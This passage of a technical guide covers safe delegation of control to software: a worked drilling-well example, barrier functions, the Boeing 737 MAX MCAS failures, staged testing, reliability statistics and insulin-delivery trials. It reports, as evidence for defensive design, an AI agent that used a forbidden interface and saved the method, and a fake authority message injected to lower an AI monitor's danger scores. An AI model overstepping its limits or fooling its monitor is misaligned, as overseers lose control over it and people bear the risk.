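In the constructed well, suppose the program wrongly opens the choke while the pumps are stopping, lowering the back pressure at the permitted maximum of 0.3 bar per second. Friction pressure is also falling by 0.2 bar per second, so the well loses 0.5 bar per second. If the monitor takes five seconds to detect this and switch to the fallback, the well loses 2.5 bar before the choke begins to close. Closing it raises the back pressure by 0.3 bar per second, which is faster than friction is falling, so the pressure then rises. The monitor therefore has to act at 462.5 bar or above to keep the pressure from falling below the pore pressure of 460 bar. If it took 20 seconds, the well would lose 10 bar, and even the normal 468.5 bar would be outside the recoverable set.

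The recoverable set also depends on how much of the pump stop remains. If the choke can change the back pressure by only 0.1 bar per second in either direction, the well keeps losing pressure after the fallback takes over, until the pumps have stopped. The monitor would then have to act at 467 bar at the start of a pump stop and at 461.5 bar five seconds before the end, so a pressure of 465 bar would be recoverable late in the stop but not at the beginning.

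Calculating a recoverable set is difficult for a process with many variables. A barrier condition is a common alternative, which limits how quickly the process may approach a limit:

dh/dt ≥ −a·h

- h is the distance from the limit. It is positive on the safe side, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the lower limit of the well, h is the pressure at the bottom minus 460 bar.
- dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, in bar per second. It is negative when the pressure is falling towards the limit.
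- a is a positive number that the designers choose, here 0.05 per second.

At a distance of 8.5 bar the pressure may fall by up to 0.425 bar per second, and at zero distance it may not fall at all. If the condition holds continuously from a safe start, the pressure can approach the limit but never cross it. While the pumps are stopping, the condition sets a minimum for what the choke must do:

| Well-bottom pressure | h | Fastest permitted fall | What the choke must do |
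|---|---|---|---|
| 468.5 bar | 8.5 bar | 0.425 bar/s | May lower the back pressure by up to 0.225 bar/s |
| 464 bar | 4 bar | 0.2 bar/s | Must at least hold it steady |
| 462 bar | 2 bar | 0.1 bar/s | Must raise it by at least 0.1 bar/s |
| 460 bar | 0 bar | 0 | Must raise it by at least 0.2 bar/s |

A filter based on this condition leaves most of the program's commands unchanged and corrects the rest as little as necessary. The fracture pressure requires a second condition, in which h is 480 bar minus the pressure in the well. A larger value of a gives the program more freedom but delays the correction.

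The guarantee can fail in several ways. A choke limited to 0.1 bar per second cannot satisfy the condition below 462 bar while the pumps are stopping, so the designers must show that a permitted command always exists. The checks must also be frequent. If the pressure keeps falling at the fastest rate permitted at one check, it reaches the limit in 1/a, or 20 seconds, so checking every 20 seconds is not enough. The monitor also relies on a calculated h, which can be wrong. With the gauge that reads 10 bar too high, it calculates 8.5 bar of clearance when the well is 1.5 bar below the pore pressure.

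A buyer should also ask how a product uses its barrier function. Su and colleagues classify barrier functions as a way to change how a policy learns, which encourages compliance but doesn't guarantee it. Enforcing the barrier function's condition on every command while the plant runs gives much stronger protection.

### Shields and contracts

A shield applies the same idea to learned policies by blocking or replacing actions that would break a written specification. Its guarantee depends on an accurate model of the process. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) reports that building a shield takes specialist work, and that recent research has tried to reduce the effort by connecting shield-building tools to standard learning software.

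Zabolotnii writes mainly about AI agents, whose dangerous actions may have no single physical limit. The paper proposes a runtime assurance contract, a policy that states what must be true before an agent may act. An action goes ahead only if every mandatory check passes, and an unknown result counts as a failure. For example, an agent preparing a medication order would have to update an out-of-date medication list and then get a qualified clinician's approval. If no clinician could respond by the deadline, the agent would wait or stop. An approval also lapses when the information it was based on changes. That rule would suit the well, where approval of 27 bar with the pumps off should lapse when they restart.

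The contract rules out adding up risk scores, because reassuring signals can outweigh one serious warning. Zabolotnii tested this on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to change a file. With example weights, a total-score rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. After adjustment in hindsight, it matched the strict rule on every case. For yes-or-no warnings that can each occur alone, the two rules always agree only if each warning is enough by itself to reach the threshold.

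The strict rule did much worse on 124 further cases, which another company's language model wrote blind. It let through 35 of 79 faulty actions because no check existed for those faults. All the cases were artificial, so these rates are weak evidence of how the rule would perform in a working plant. The cause of the failures still matters, because a monitor with no information about a weak layer of rock will pass a command that breaks the layer, however strictly it applies its other checks.

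Blocking an action also has different effects in a plant than it does with a coding agent, where the file stays as it was. If a failed check holds the back pressure at 15 bar while the pumps are stopping, the well loses 12 bar of pressure and fluid enters the well. So for continuous control, a failed check has to start a fallback that keeps adjusting the choke.

A check can stop only the commands that pass through it. Zabolotnii cites a developers' report of an agent that found an interface outside the rules of its task, used it despite being told not to, and saved the method for later. On a rig, the program's only connection to the choke should therefore pass through the check that enforces its limits.

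### Separate protection and shared faults

A protection layer has to work when the program, its limits and its monitor have all failed. Suppose the program gives a dangerous command once in ten years, and the protection fails on 1 percent of the occasions when the well needs it:

0.1 errors a year × 0.01 = 0.001 harmful events a year

That is one event in 1,000 years. But the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. If a tenth of the errors come from a sensor that the program and the protection share, the protection will miss all of those:

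| Source of the error | Errors a year | Chance that protection fails | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sensor | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Total | 0.1 | | about 0.011 |

The company should now expect harm about once in 92 years, eleven times as often as before. Better protection equipment would barely help, because even if it failed on only 0.1 percent of demands, the total would still be about 0.010 a year. Reducing the shared errors from a tenth to a hundredth would cut it to about 0.002, so the money is better spent on a second sensor with its own cable and power supply.

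The other figures need checking too. The 1 percent depends on how often the crew tests the equipment. If the crew tests a valve annually, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average. With one such failure every 50 years, the valve is out of order 1 percent of the time. Testing every two years would double that figure. The rate of errors can also change after the handover, because an optimiser that saves money by running closer to a limit may call on the protection more often. With the same equipment, ten times as many demands would mean ten times as much harm.

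A program and its protection can share more than sensors. They may use the same friction figure or the same modeller's assumption about the rock. A monitor built from a language model can read the same text as the program it checks. Zabolotnii describes a research system that paused any action to which a monitoring model gave a danger score of at least 3 out of 10. When testers inserted a fake message from the user, its false claim of authority reached the monitor through the text being scored, and the average score for a harmful action dropped from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of the 30 runs, the score was too low to trigger a pause.

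### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. In some conditions outside normal flying, such as an approaching stall, this made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing's solution was flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moves the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down (US Federal Aviation Administration [FAA], 2020).

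MCAS set the operating parameter, the stabiliser's position, in closed-loop mode. It acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing expanded MCAS's authority late in development. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the change through Boeing's internal records. At first, MCAS could act only at high speed and move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found poor handling near stalls at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

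Boeing did not update some certification documents to describe MCAS's wider role. Within hours of approving the redesign, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an official who did not know about the redesign agreed. Boeing employees had decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact".

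The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether this left MCAS vulnerable to a single sensor failure. The committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing already had a more cautious design on a military tanker, where MCAS used at least two sensors, acted once per activation and had limited power over the stabiliser. The tanker's pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the control column.

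On the 737 MAX, MCAS had a limit on the size of each command but not on their total. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. If the pilot corrected the movement with the electric trim switch and then released it, MCAS reset and, five seconds later, pushed the nose down again. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* traces this to MCAS resetting after the pilot had trimmed the aircraft, when it should have reset after the angle of attack had fallen.

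A test pilot noticed in June 2016 that MCAS was undoing his corrections. One engineer wrote that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim" but did not consider it a safety problem. Participants in a review meeting decided against a redesign, and Boeing judged that repeated activation was no worse than a single activation.

The crew was the last safeguard. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and deal with it within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that it told the FAA. The assumption of a quick response matched FAA guidance, but an international review panel could find no studies supporting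 that guidance. Because of this assumption, Boeing did not rate the hazard highly enough to require a second sensor.

The crew were not an independent protection layer either, because the sensor fault that made their intervention necessary also made it harder for them to work out what was happening. A false angle-of-attack reading could activate MCAS while also corrupting the airspeed and altitude displays and triggering a stall warning that shook the control column. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to this combination of warnings.

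On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a replacement sensor that a workshop had miscalibrated during a repair. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes while the pilots tried to counter it. Investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

MCAS had also activated on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but that crew landed safely. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes contributing factors from the Indonesian report, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and missing log entries about the stall warning and the emergency checklist. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that Boeing's assumptions about how the crew would respond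 were incorrect. On 10 March 2019, before Boeing had corrected the software, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The FAA's account of the redesign reads like a list of the limits that had been missing:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | It compares two and cannot act on them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
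| It could activate repeatedly | It acts once, and can act again only after the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Nothing limited the total movement | It stops at a position that leaves the pilot enough control with the column alone |
| A fault in a flight control computer could move the stabiliser | A monitor across the computers detects and shuts down erroneous commands |
| Safety depended on a quick response by the crew | Besides the software changes, Boeing added or revised eight procedures, and pilots need more training |

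Boeing also made the sensor disagreement alert work on every aircraft. In the original software, it appeared only if the airline had bought an optional display. The FAA concluded that no failure of the redesigned system requires exceptional skill or immediate action from the pilots. The FAA had also approved the original aircraft, so its judgement alone might not reassure everyone, but the changes address the faults that the committee and the Indonesian investigators identified. The FAA's new requirement that safety must not depend on how promptly a person carries out an emergency procedure is a good one for any closed-loop system.

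### What tight limits cost

Tighter limits are not always safer overall, and they can cancel the benefit of handing over the decision. In the buildings, Luo and colleagues regularly compared their program's choices with those of the old controller. Several times, the program would have chosen the same action as the old controller if the program's limits had allowed it. The team and the equipment company then relaxed the limits. Some limits on measurements were so tight that both controllers broke them.

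A limit on the wrong quantity can also waste money. In one building, the water in a shared pipe had to stay at or below 45 degrees Fahrenheit, but a chiller's own sensor read 2 degrees higher than the sensor in the pipe. A setpoint of 45 therefore produced water at 43, so the program learned to choose 47. A strict limit of 45 on the setpoint would have prevented this harmless saving. It would also have kept the water from getting too warm if somebody recalibrated the chiller's sensor, because a setpoint of 47 would then produce water at 47 until the program adjusted. Whether to limit the setpoint or the water temperature in the pipe depends on how much harm two extra degrees can do.

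A monitor can also trip when nothing is wrong. If ordinary disturbances move the pressure in the constructed well by 4 bar, it sometimes falls to 464.5 bar. A monitor set to trip at 462.5 bar would not respond, but one set at 465 for extra safety would interrupt normal work. Sensor noise causes false trips even when the threshold is sensible. A monitor that checks once a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks will trip needlessly about every 12 days. A crew that has learned to expect false trips may bypass the monitor, which is more dangerous than a slightly looser threshold. Requiring two consecutive bad readings prevents many false trips but leaves the fallback less time to recover.

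### Choosing a fallback

On the 737 MAX, switching MCAS off is an adequate fallback. According to Leeham News, the software disables MCAS and the related speed-trim function when the two sensors disagree, and the aircraft can fly without either. The design would not meet the regulations without MCAS, but flying without it for the rest of one flight is far safer than letting it act on a false reading.

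Many processes have no such off switch. Abruptly stopping a vasopressor can let a patient's blood pressure collapse, so a dosing program would normally need to continue the last dose a clinician accepted and alert staff. In the buildings, the fallback was the old controller, which the owners had to keep in working order. Even then, if the program had just turned a chiller off and the two-hour rule also applied to the old controller, the building could be short of cooling until the two hours were up. The definition of the recoverable set therefore has to account for the program's recent actions.

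For the constructed well, the fallback so far has been to hold 22.5 bar of back pressure. With the pumps on, this would break the weak layer halfway down, because the pressure there would be 220.75 + 6 + 22.5 = 249.25 bar and the layer breaks at 245 bar. No other constant back pressure works either, because the bottom of the well needs at least 18.5 bar with the pumps off, and the weak layer can stand no more than 18.25 bar with the pumps on.

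The fallback must therefore follow the pumps, but it can still be a single line that an engineer can check in advance:

back pressure = 21 bar − half the friction

This gives 15 bar with the pumps at full speed and 21 bar with them off. Because half of the friction acts above the weak layer, the pressure there stays at 241.75 bar. The pressure at the bottom varies between 468.5 and 462.5 bar. This leaves a margin that is thin for routine drilling but acceptable while the driller takes over.

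The rule needs a pump-speed reading that does not come from the program's flow meter, and a back-pressure gauge that the program does not use. If either is lost, the driller should stop adjusting the choke and seal the well. Sealing the well also carries risks, since fluid that has already entered may raise the pressure on the weak layer. The company has to work out how much pressure the layer can take with the well closed before drilling starts, because there may be no time during an emergency.

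## Testing before handing over control

The program, limits and fallback for the constructed well so far exist only as a design. Companies usually test such an arrangement in stages, starting where a mistake does no harm and ending with the program controlling the real process.

| Stage | What the program does | What it can reveal | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of records | Receives old sensor data | Crashes, absurd values, trouble with missing data | The effect of its own commands |
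| Simulation | Controls a model of the process | Unstable control, responses to dangerous faults | Anything missing from the model |
| Hardware in the loop | Controls the model through the real controllers and wiring | Delays, wrong units, a fallback that doesn't start | The real process |
| Shadow mode | Receives live data while a log records its unused outputs | Bad live data, conditions missing from old records | The effect of its own commands |
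| Advisory mode | Proposes values to a person | Whether people understand the proposals | The values that people reject |
| Closed loop, narrow limits | Sets values within a small range | The real response to its commands | Commands outside that range |
| Closed loop, wider limits | Sets values across its operating envelope | Clashes with other controllers and with the crew's work | Failures too rare for the length of the trial |

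The three phases at the Fadhili gas plant belong to the last two stages. The earlier stages are cheaper and allow tests that nobody would run on a real well, such as making a flow meter fail while the pumps are stopping.

A simulator tests a program only under the conditions its builders chose to include. If the real well has a weak layer that the model lacks, a program that handles every simulated pipe connection safely can still break that layer during the first real one. A learned policy should also be tested in a second simulator, built by other people, because training may have fitted the policy to the first simulator's errors.

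Hardware-in-the-loop testing catches faults in the connection between the program and the equipment. For example, if someone has reduced the resolution of a pressure signal, a purely simulated test will miss the change, but a test through the real data link will show the choke moving in jumps.

### What shadow mode leaves out

Shadow mode tests a program on real, current data at almost no risk. But because the program's outputs aren't used, every reading it receives results from the driller's decisions rather than its own. The log therefore shows only how the program responds to a well that the driller is controlling competently.

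Suppose the well is 2 bar below its target of 468.5 bar. Every 10 seconds, the program corrects the back pressure by the full error on the display, but the display takes 25 seconds to show a change at the choke. In shadow mode, the driller raises the back pressure by 2 bar and waits. The program proposes the same 2 bar, repeats the proposal twice before the display shows the change, and then proposes no change. An engineer reading the log would find that the program's proposals agreed with the driller's action.

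In closed-loop mode, all three proposals take effect, and the back pressure rises by 6 bar instead of 2. The program then reacts to the excess too late and overcorrects in the other direction. If nothing limits the choke, the swings grow:

| Time after the first correction | Well-bottom pressure |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 472.5 bar |
| 70 seconds | 460.5 bar |
| 110 seconds | 482.5 bar, and the rock breaks |

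A simulator with the right delay would expose this fault in minutes. Shadow mode could run for a year without doing so.

Once a program acts, it can be hard to tell whether its actions were necessary. If software brakes a self-driving car and no crash follows, the car may not have needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that engineers must then use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The reconstruction depends on a model and may not establish whether the intervention was needed.

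The same paper finds that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. "Two errors in 1,000 connections" could mean two needless adjustments of the choke or two occasions when the program failed to respond to fluid entering the well. The log should therefore record the type of each error, along with the software version, sensor readings and operating conditions.

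### Judging a new policy from old decisions

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how well a new policy would have performed from records of decisions that other people or programs made. AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management*, recommend it for learned policies that control heart devices, because live trial and error on patients is unacceptable. The basic method gives each recorded decision a weight:

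weight = probability that the new policy takes the recorded action ÷ probability that the old decision-maker took it

If the new policy would choose a certain dose twice as often as the doctors did, each record of that dose counts double. When a record contains a series of decisions, its weight is the product of the weights for each decision. The weighted average of the recorded outcomes estimates the average outcome under the new policy.

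The method fails when the old and new decisions rarely agree. If no doctor ever gave the dose the program recommends, there is no record to weight. If the program recommends exactly one dose at each decision, a patient's record counts only if the doctors gave the recommended dose every time.

The sepsis program described earlier learned from the records of 17,083 patients and made a decision every four hours. Suppose its doses matched the doctors' half the time, independently at each decision. Over ten decisions, all the doses would match for one patient in 1,024, or about 17 patients. One more or one fewer death among them would change the estimated survival rate by about 6 percentage points. Over 20 decisions, probably no patient would match.

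Real agreement is not independent in this way. Doctors and software probably agree most often about routine cases, so the few patients who count towards the estimate may also be the easiest to treat. Doctors may have chosen doses for reasons that nobody recorded, such as how ill the patient looked, and the weights cannot correct for those. There are also fewest records where the new policy would change treatment the most. Off-policy evaluation is useful for rejecting a bad policy early, but a good result is weak grounds for letting a policy act.

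### How long a failure-free run has to be

A program that has controlled a real or simulated process without failing still leaves open how often it will fail in future. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability of getting through t hours without one is:

e^(−rt)

To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below r, the run must be so long that software failing at that rate would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

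e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | About 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | About 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | About 342 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | About 342,000 years |

The same rule applies to separate occasions. To show that the choke program mishandles fewer than one pipe connection in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 connections without a failure, or 30 wells with 100 connections each. If one failure occurs, the number needed rises from 3 divided by the target failure rate to about 4.7 divided by that rate, or roughly 4,700 connections.

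*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, applied similar arithmetic to aircraft. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it calculated that testers would expect to wait over 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

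Testers could try to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, successive fixes cut the chance of failure per input from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some period without failure, the chance that it will survive another period of the same length is only 50:50. By their formula, a year without failure gives 95 percent confidence that the program will run without failure for just the next 19 days. They add that anyone who wants to be confident of a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must more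 or less believe in the million before testing starts.

Testing is still useful despite these results, because many systems don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. In the earlier example, one dangerous command every ten years was tolerable because a separate protection system caught 99 percent of such commands. Showing that rate takes about 30 years of failure-free running, or one year on 30 similar wells, which a large company could manage. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that when people are known to make mistakes at a task, as in some surgery, even a moderately dependable machine may reduce the risk.

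Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a program decides every five minutes and each simulated decision takes a tenth of a second, 30,000 hours of operation take only 10 hours to simulate. Even 3 billion hours would take about six weeks on 1,000 computers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at this argument and agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the means of deciding whether each result was correct. Three billion simulated hours are strong evidence about how the program behaves in the simulator, but running more hours will not correct an error in the simulator itself, such as a wrong value for friction.

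The 3 ÷ r rule also assumes that the tests are independent, and 100 connections in the same well, with the same mud and rock, may not be. Suppose the program has a fault that spoils every connection in a certain kind of rock and none elsewhere. The 3,000 connections then amount to 30 independent tests, one per well, and the company has shown only that the fault affects fewer than about one well in ten.

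*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that, unless assessors start with enough confidence in the software, a growing failure-free record will eventually lower that confidence. This makes some sense, since a very long run without failures can be a sign that each test is repeating the last. Testing on a variety of wells is therefore worth more than testing extra connections on one well.

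### What prior confidence can add

By the time a company tests a program, it has already read the design, simulated the faults and perhaps used similar software. Bayesian methods combine the confidence gained from this experience with the test record, but they usually require assessors to state a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can justify.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask for much less. The assessor states only the probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all. The method then assumes the worst about everything else and calculates how likely the system is to get through a given amount of future operation. Applied to the well after 100 failure-free connections, their results give:

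| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further connections, with 95 percent confidence of no failure |
|---|---|
| 92 percent | 500 |
| 82 percent | 100 |
| 50 percent | 20 |
| 7 percent | 4 |

The company needs to know whether drilling the next few wells is an acceptable risk, which is a more practical question than whether the failure rate is below one in a billion. After drilling those wells, it can recalculate the risk.

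The answer depends heavily on the first column, where people can easily be too generous. Bishop and colleagues mention two expensively developed systems that failed badly. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of not starting properly, and the original control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Complete freedom from dangerous faults is plausible for a one-line fallback rule but rarely for a learned policy. Bishop and colleagues suggest using confidence in a very low failure rate instead, an approximation that holds for a short early period.

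The method also assumes that every connection carries the same risk, independent of the others, and that neither the software nor its conditions change. A company that expands can use up its allowance quickly. One rig might take a year to make 500 connections, but ten similar rigs would make them in about five weeks. Bishop and colleagues calculate that confidence that would cover the next five years for a fleet of constant size would cover only about the next year and a half for one growing at a steady rate.

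If the company had no good reason to think the first 100 connections were safe, completing them without incident doesn't justify the decision to attempt them, either. The people on the rig bore the risk before that evidence existed.

### What a software update does to the count

Strictly, an update resets the count to zero, because the failure-free hours came from software that is no longer running. A company that updates its program every month gets about 730 hours from each version on one well. To collect 30,000 hours on a version before replacing it, the company would need about 41 wells running continuously.

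Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the program could become. They wrote that running the software for a long time seemed to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that carrying over the old version's record to the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new version is certainly better. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be faultless or to fail on one connection in 10, and the update reduces that failure rate to one in 100. The new version then passes 100 connections without a failure.

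An assessor who reuses the old figures would put the chance of failure on the next connection at about 1 in 380,000, since software that fails one time in 10 would almost never get through 100 connections without failing. The correct figure for the new version is about 1 in 370, roughly a thousand times higher, because after the update the possible fault would cause failures less often and so be more likely to go undetected in the test.

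Slight doubt about the improvement matters even more. Suppose the old version is known to fail once in 1,000 connections, and the company is 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. By the formula in the same paper, the worst-case expected failure probability before any testing is about 10 percent, because the worst case assumes that if the new version is worse, it fails every time. Some tests of the new version can quickly rule out that extreme case, which is a good reason never to skip them.

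The same question arises when conditions change but the software does not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that had operated in a city in winter and was about to operate there in summer. Assessors were 90 percent confident that summer was no more dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counted for as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence added less and less. This ratio depends on the numbers chosen, so it does not transfer directly to drilling. The method also requires grounds for believing that the new conditions are no worse, which a company moving from strong rock to weak rock does not have. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

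### Trials of automated insulin delivery

Medicine has the best controlled evidence on delegated operating parameters, because researchers can randomly assign people to software or ordinary treatment. One example is insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin. Too little insulin lets glucose rise and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which in severe cases leads to seizures or unconsciousness. An automated system reads a glucose sensor, calculates the dose and delivers it through a pump, although users of many systems still have to enter their meals.

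*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a six-month randomised trial at 32 centres in North America, Europe and New Zealand. Researchers assigned 129 people to automated delivery and 123 to injections. Among those who started with poorly controlled glucose, HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over several months, ended 0.7 percentage points lower with automation than with injections. Among the others, automation cut the time spent with low glucose by 4.8 percentage points, or about 69 minutes a day. The automated group had 1.82 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 patient-years, or about one episode in a trial of this size.

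The injection group had no pump, and some of its members had no continuous sensor, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting software choose the dose. A smaller study, *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, comes closer. It randomised the order in which 29 adults with well-controlled diabetes used their usual pump and a closed-loop system. Their glucose was in the target range 65.6 percent of the time with the usual pump and 76.2 percent with the closed loop, a gain of about two and a half hours a day. Only 11 of them had used a glucose sensor in their usual care, so the sensor may account for part of the gain.

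The benefits are clear in trials of this size, but rare harms are not. In the six-month trial, 129 people for half a year make 64.5 person-years. By the 3 ÷ r rule, a harm that never occurred in the automated group could still have a true rate of:

3 ÷ 64.5 = 0.047 per person-year

That is one event for every 21 or 22 users each year, or about 4,700 a year among 100,000 users. In a 12-week trial, *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, none of the 46 people using automation had severe hypoglycaemia. But the trial covered only about 11.5 person-years of use, so its result is compatible with one severe episode a year for every four users.

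Combining trials can reveal harms that individual trials miss. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled six trials with 519 participants and found eight cases of ketoacidosis, seven of them in the automated groups. It estimates that automation multiplied the rate by 2.24, with a 95 percent interval of 1.13 to 4.42. That interval looks too narrow for so few cases, since the usual approximation gives a range of roughly 0.3 to 18. The result is a reason to look for more cases, but it doesn't reliably show that automation doubles the risk.

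A separate review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, found that investigators consistently attributed ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets (the tubing that carries insulin into the body) or to people not using the device as instructed, rather than to the algorithm. This matters to whoever has to fix the problem, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to hand over the dose, because the patient is exposed to failures anywhere in the system. If the tubing blocks, the program goes on ordering insulin that never arrives, much as the choke program can order a pressure that a jammed choke doesn't deliver. The review also found that 60 percent of very young children using automation had adverse events of some kind, against 32 percent under standard care, so results from adults may not apply to them.

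Newer evidence extends the benefit to type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) pooled ten randomised trials totalling 786 participants in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*. Automation increased time in the normal range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026) caution in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* that studies in this group are few and often small.

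One measure from these trials, how often participants left closed-loop control, deserves copying in industry. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* describes a study without a control group that covered more than 20,229 days. Participants left closed-loop control an average of 1.2 times a week each, either by choice or because a sensor had expired or needed calibration, and about a quarter of these exits came at night. A company needs this count as well as its average results to judge how much work the fallback and the crew will have to do.

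Larger trials have also compared settings for devices that already act automatically. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock or rapid pacing when it detects a dangerous rhythm. AbuBaha and colleagues describe MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial with 1,500 patients that compared conventional settings with two more cautious ones, which either waited longer or required a faster heartbeat before acting. The share of patients who received inappropriate treatment fell from 20 percent to about 4 percent. Deaths also fell, to less than half the conventional rate with the setting that required a faster heartbeat. Without a trial of the working device, designers might have assumed that a quicker response was safer.

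### A promotion rule for the well

Before testing starts, the company should write down the evidence it needs for each increase in authority, because after months of work and expense almost any result can look good enough. The rule below is an example for the choke program. The program fails if it requests a back pressure that would bring any part of the open hole within 2.5 bar of its pore or fracture pressure, even if a limit or the driller stops the request. Such requests are more common than accidents, so the company can learn from them sooner.

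| Next stage | Evidence needed to enter it |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Replay of 30 past wells with no crash and no unexplained value |
| Hardware in the loop | 30,000 simulated connections without a failure, and a safe response to every scenario from the hazard analysis |
| Shadow mode | 300 deliberate faults on the real controllers, with the fallback taking over within five seconds each time |
| Advisory mode | 300 live connections on at least three wells, with an explanation for every difference of more than 2 bar from the driller's value |
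| Closed loop, within 2 bar of a table the driller has approved | 300 advisory connections without a failure, counting rejected proposals |
| Closed loop, within the full limits | 300 closed-loop connections without a failure, on at least three wells |
| Each extension after that | No failure so far, and no more new connections than the program has already completed in closed-loop mode |

The 300 deliberate faults show, with 95 percent confidence, that the fallback fails less than 1 percent of the time on faults of those kinds. The narrow closed-loop stage doesn't depend on the program being right. If the first wells have 8.5 bar to spare throughout the open hole, a program confined to within 2 bar of a correct table will always leave at least 6.5 bar.

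The wider stage does depend on the program, so the last row limits each extension. After 300 connections without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 percent. At that rate, the next 300 connections would produce three dangerous requests on average, and if separate protection misses 1 percent of those, 0.03 harmful events would result. Allowing 3,000 connections at once would raise that figure to 0.3. If the company instead doubles the total each time, from 300 to 600 to 1,200, the worst case stays at about 0.03 per extension, because each doubling without a failure halves the possible failure rate while the number of new connections doubles.

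After any failure, the program goes back at least one stage until the company has found the cause, and the corrected program is a new version with a new count. The person who approves each promotion should not be responsible for the project's schedule. If a 3 percent chance of harm per extension is too high for this well, the company can take smaller steps or improve the protection. Halving the length of each extension would halve its risk, while protection that misses only one dangerous command in 1,000 would cut the risk from 3 percent to 0.3 percent.

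## Keeping a person able to step in

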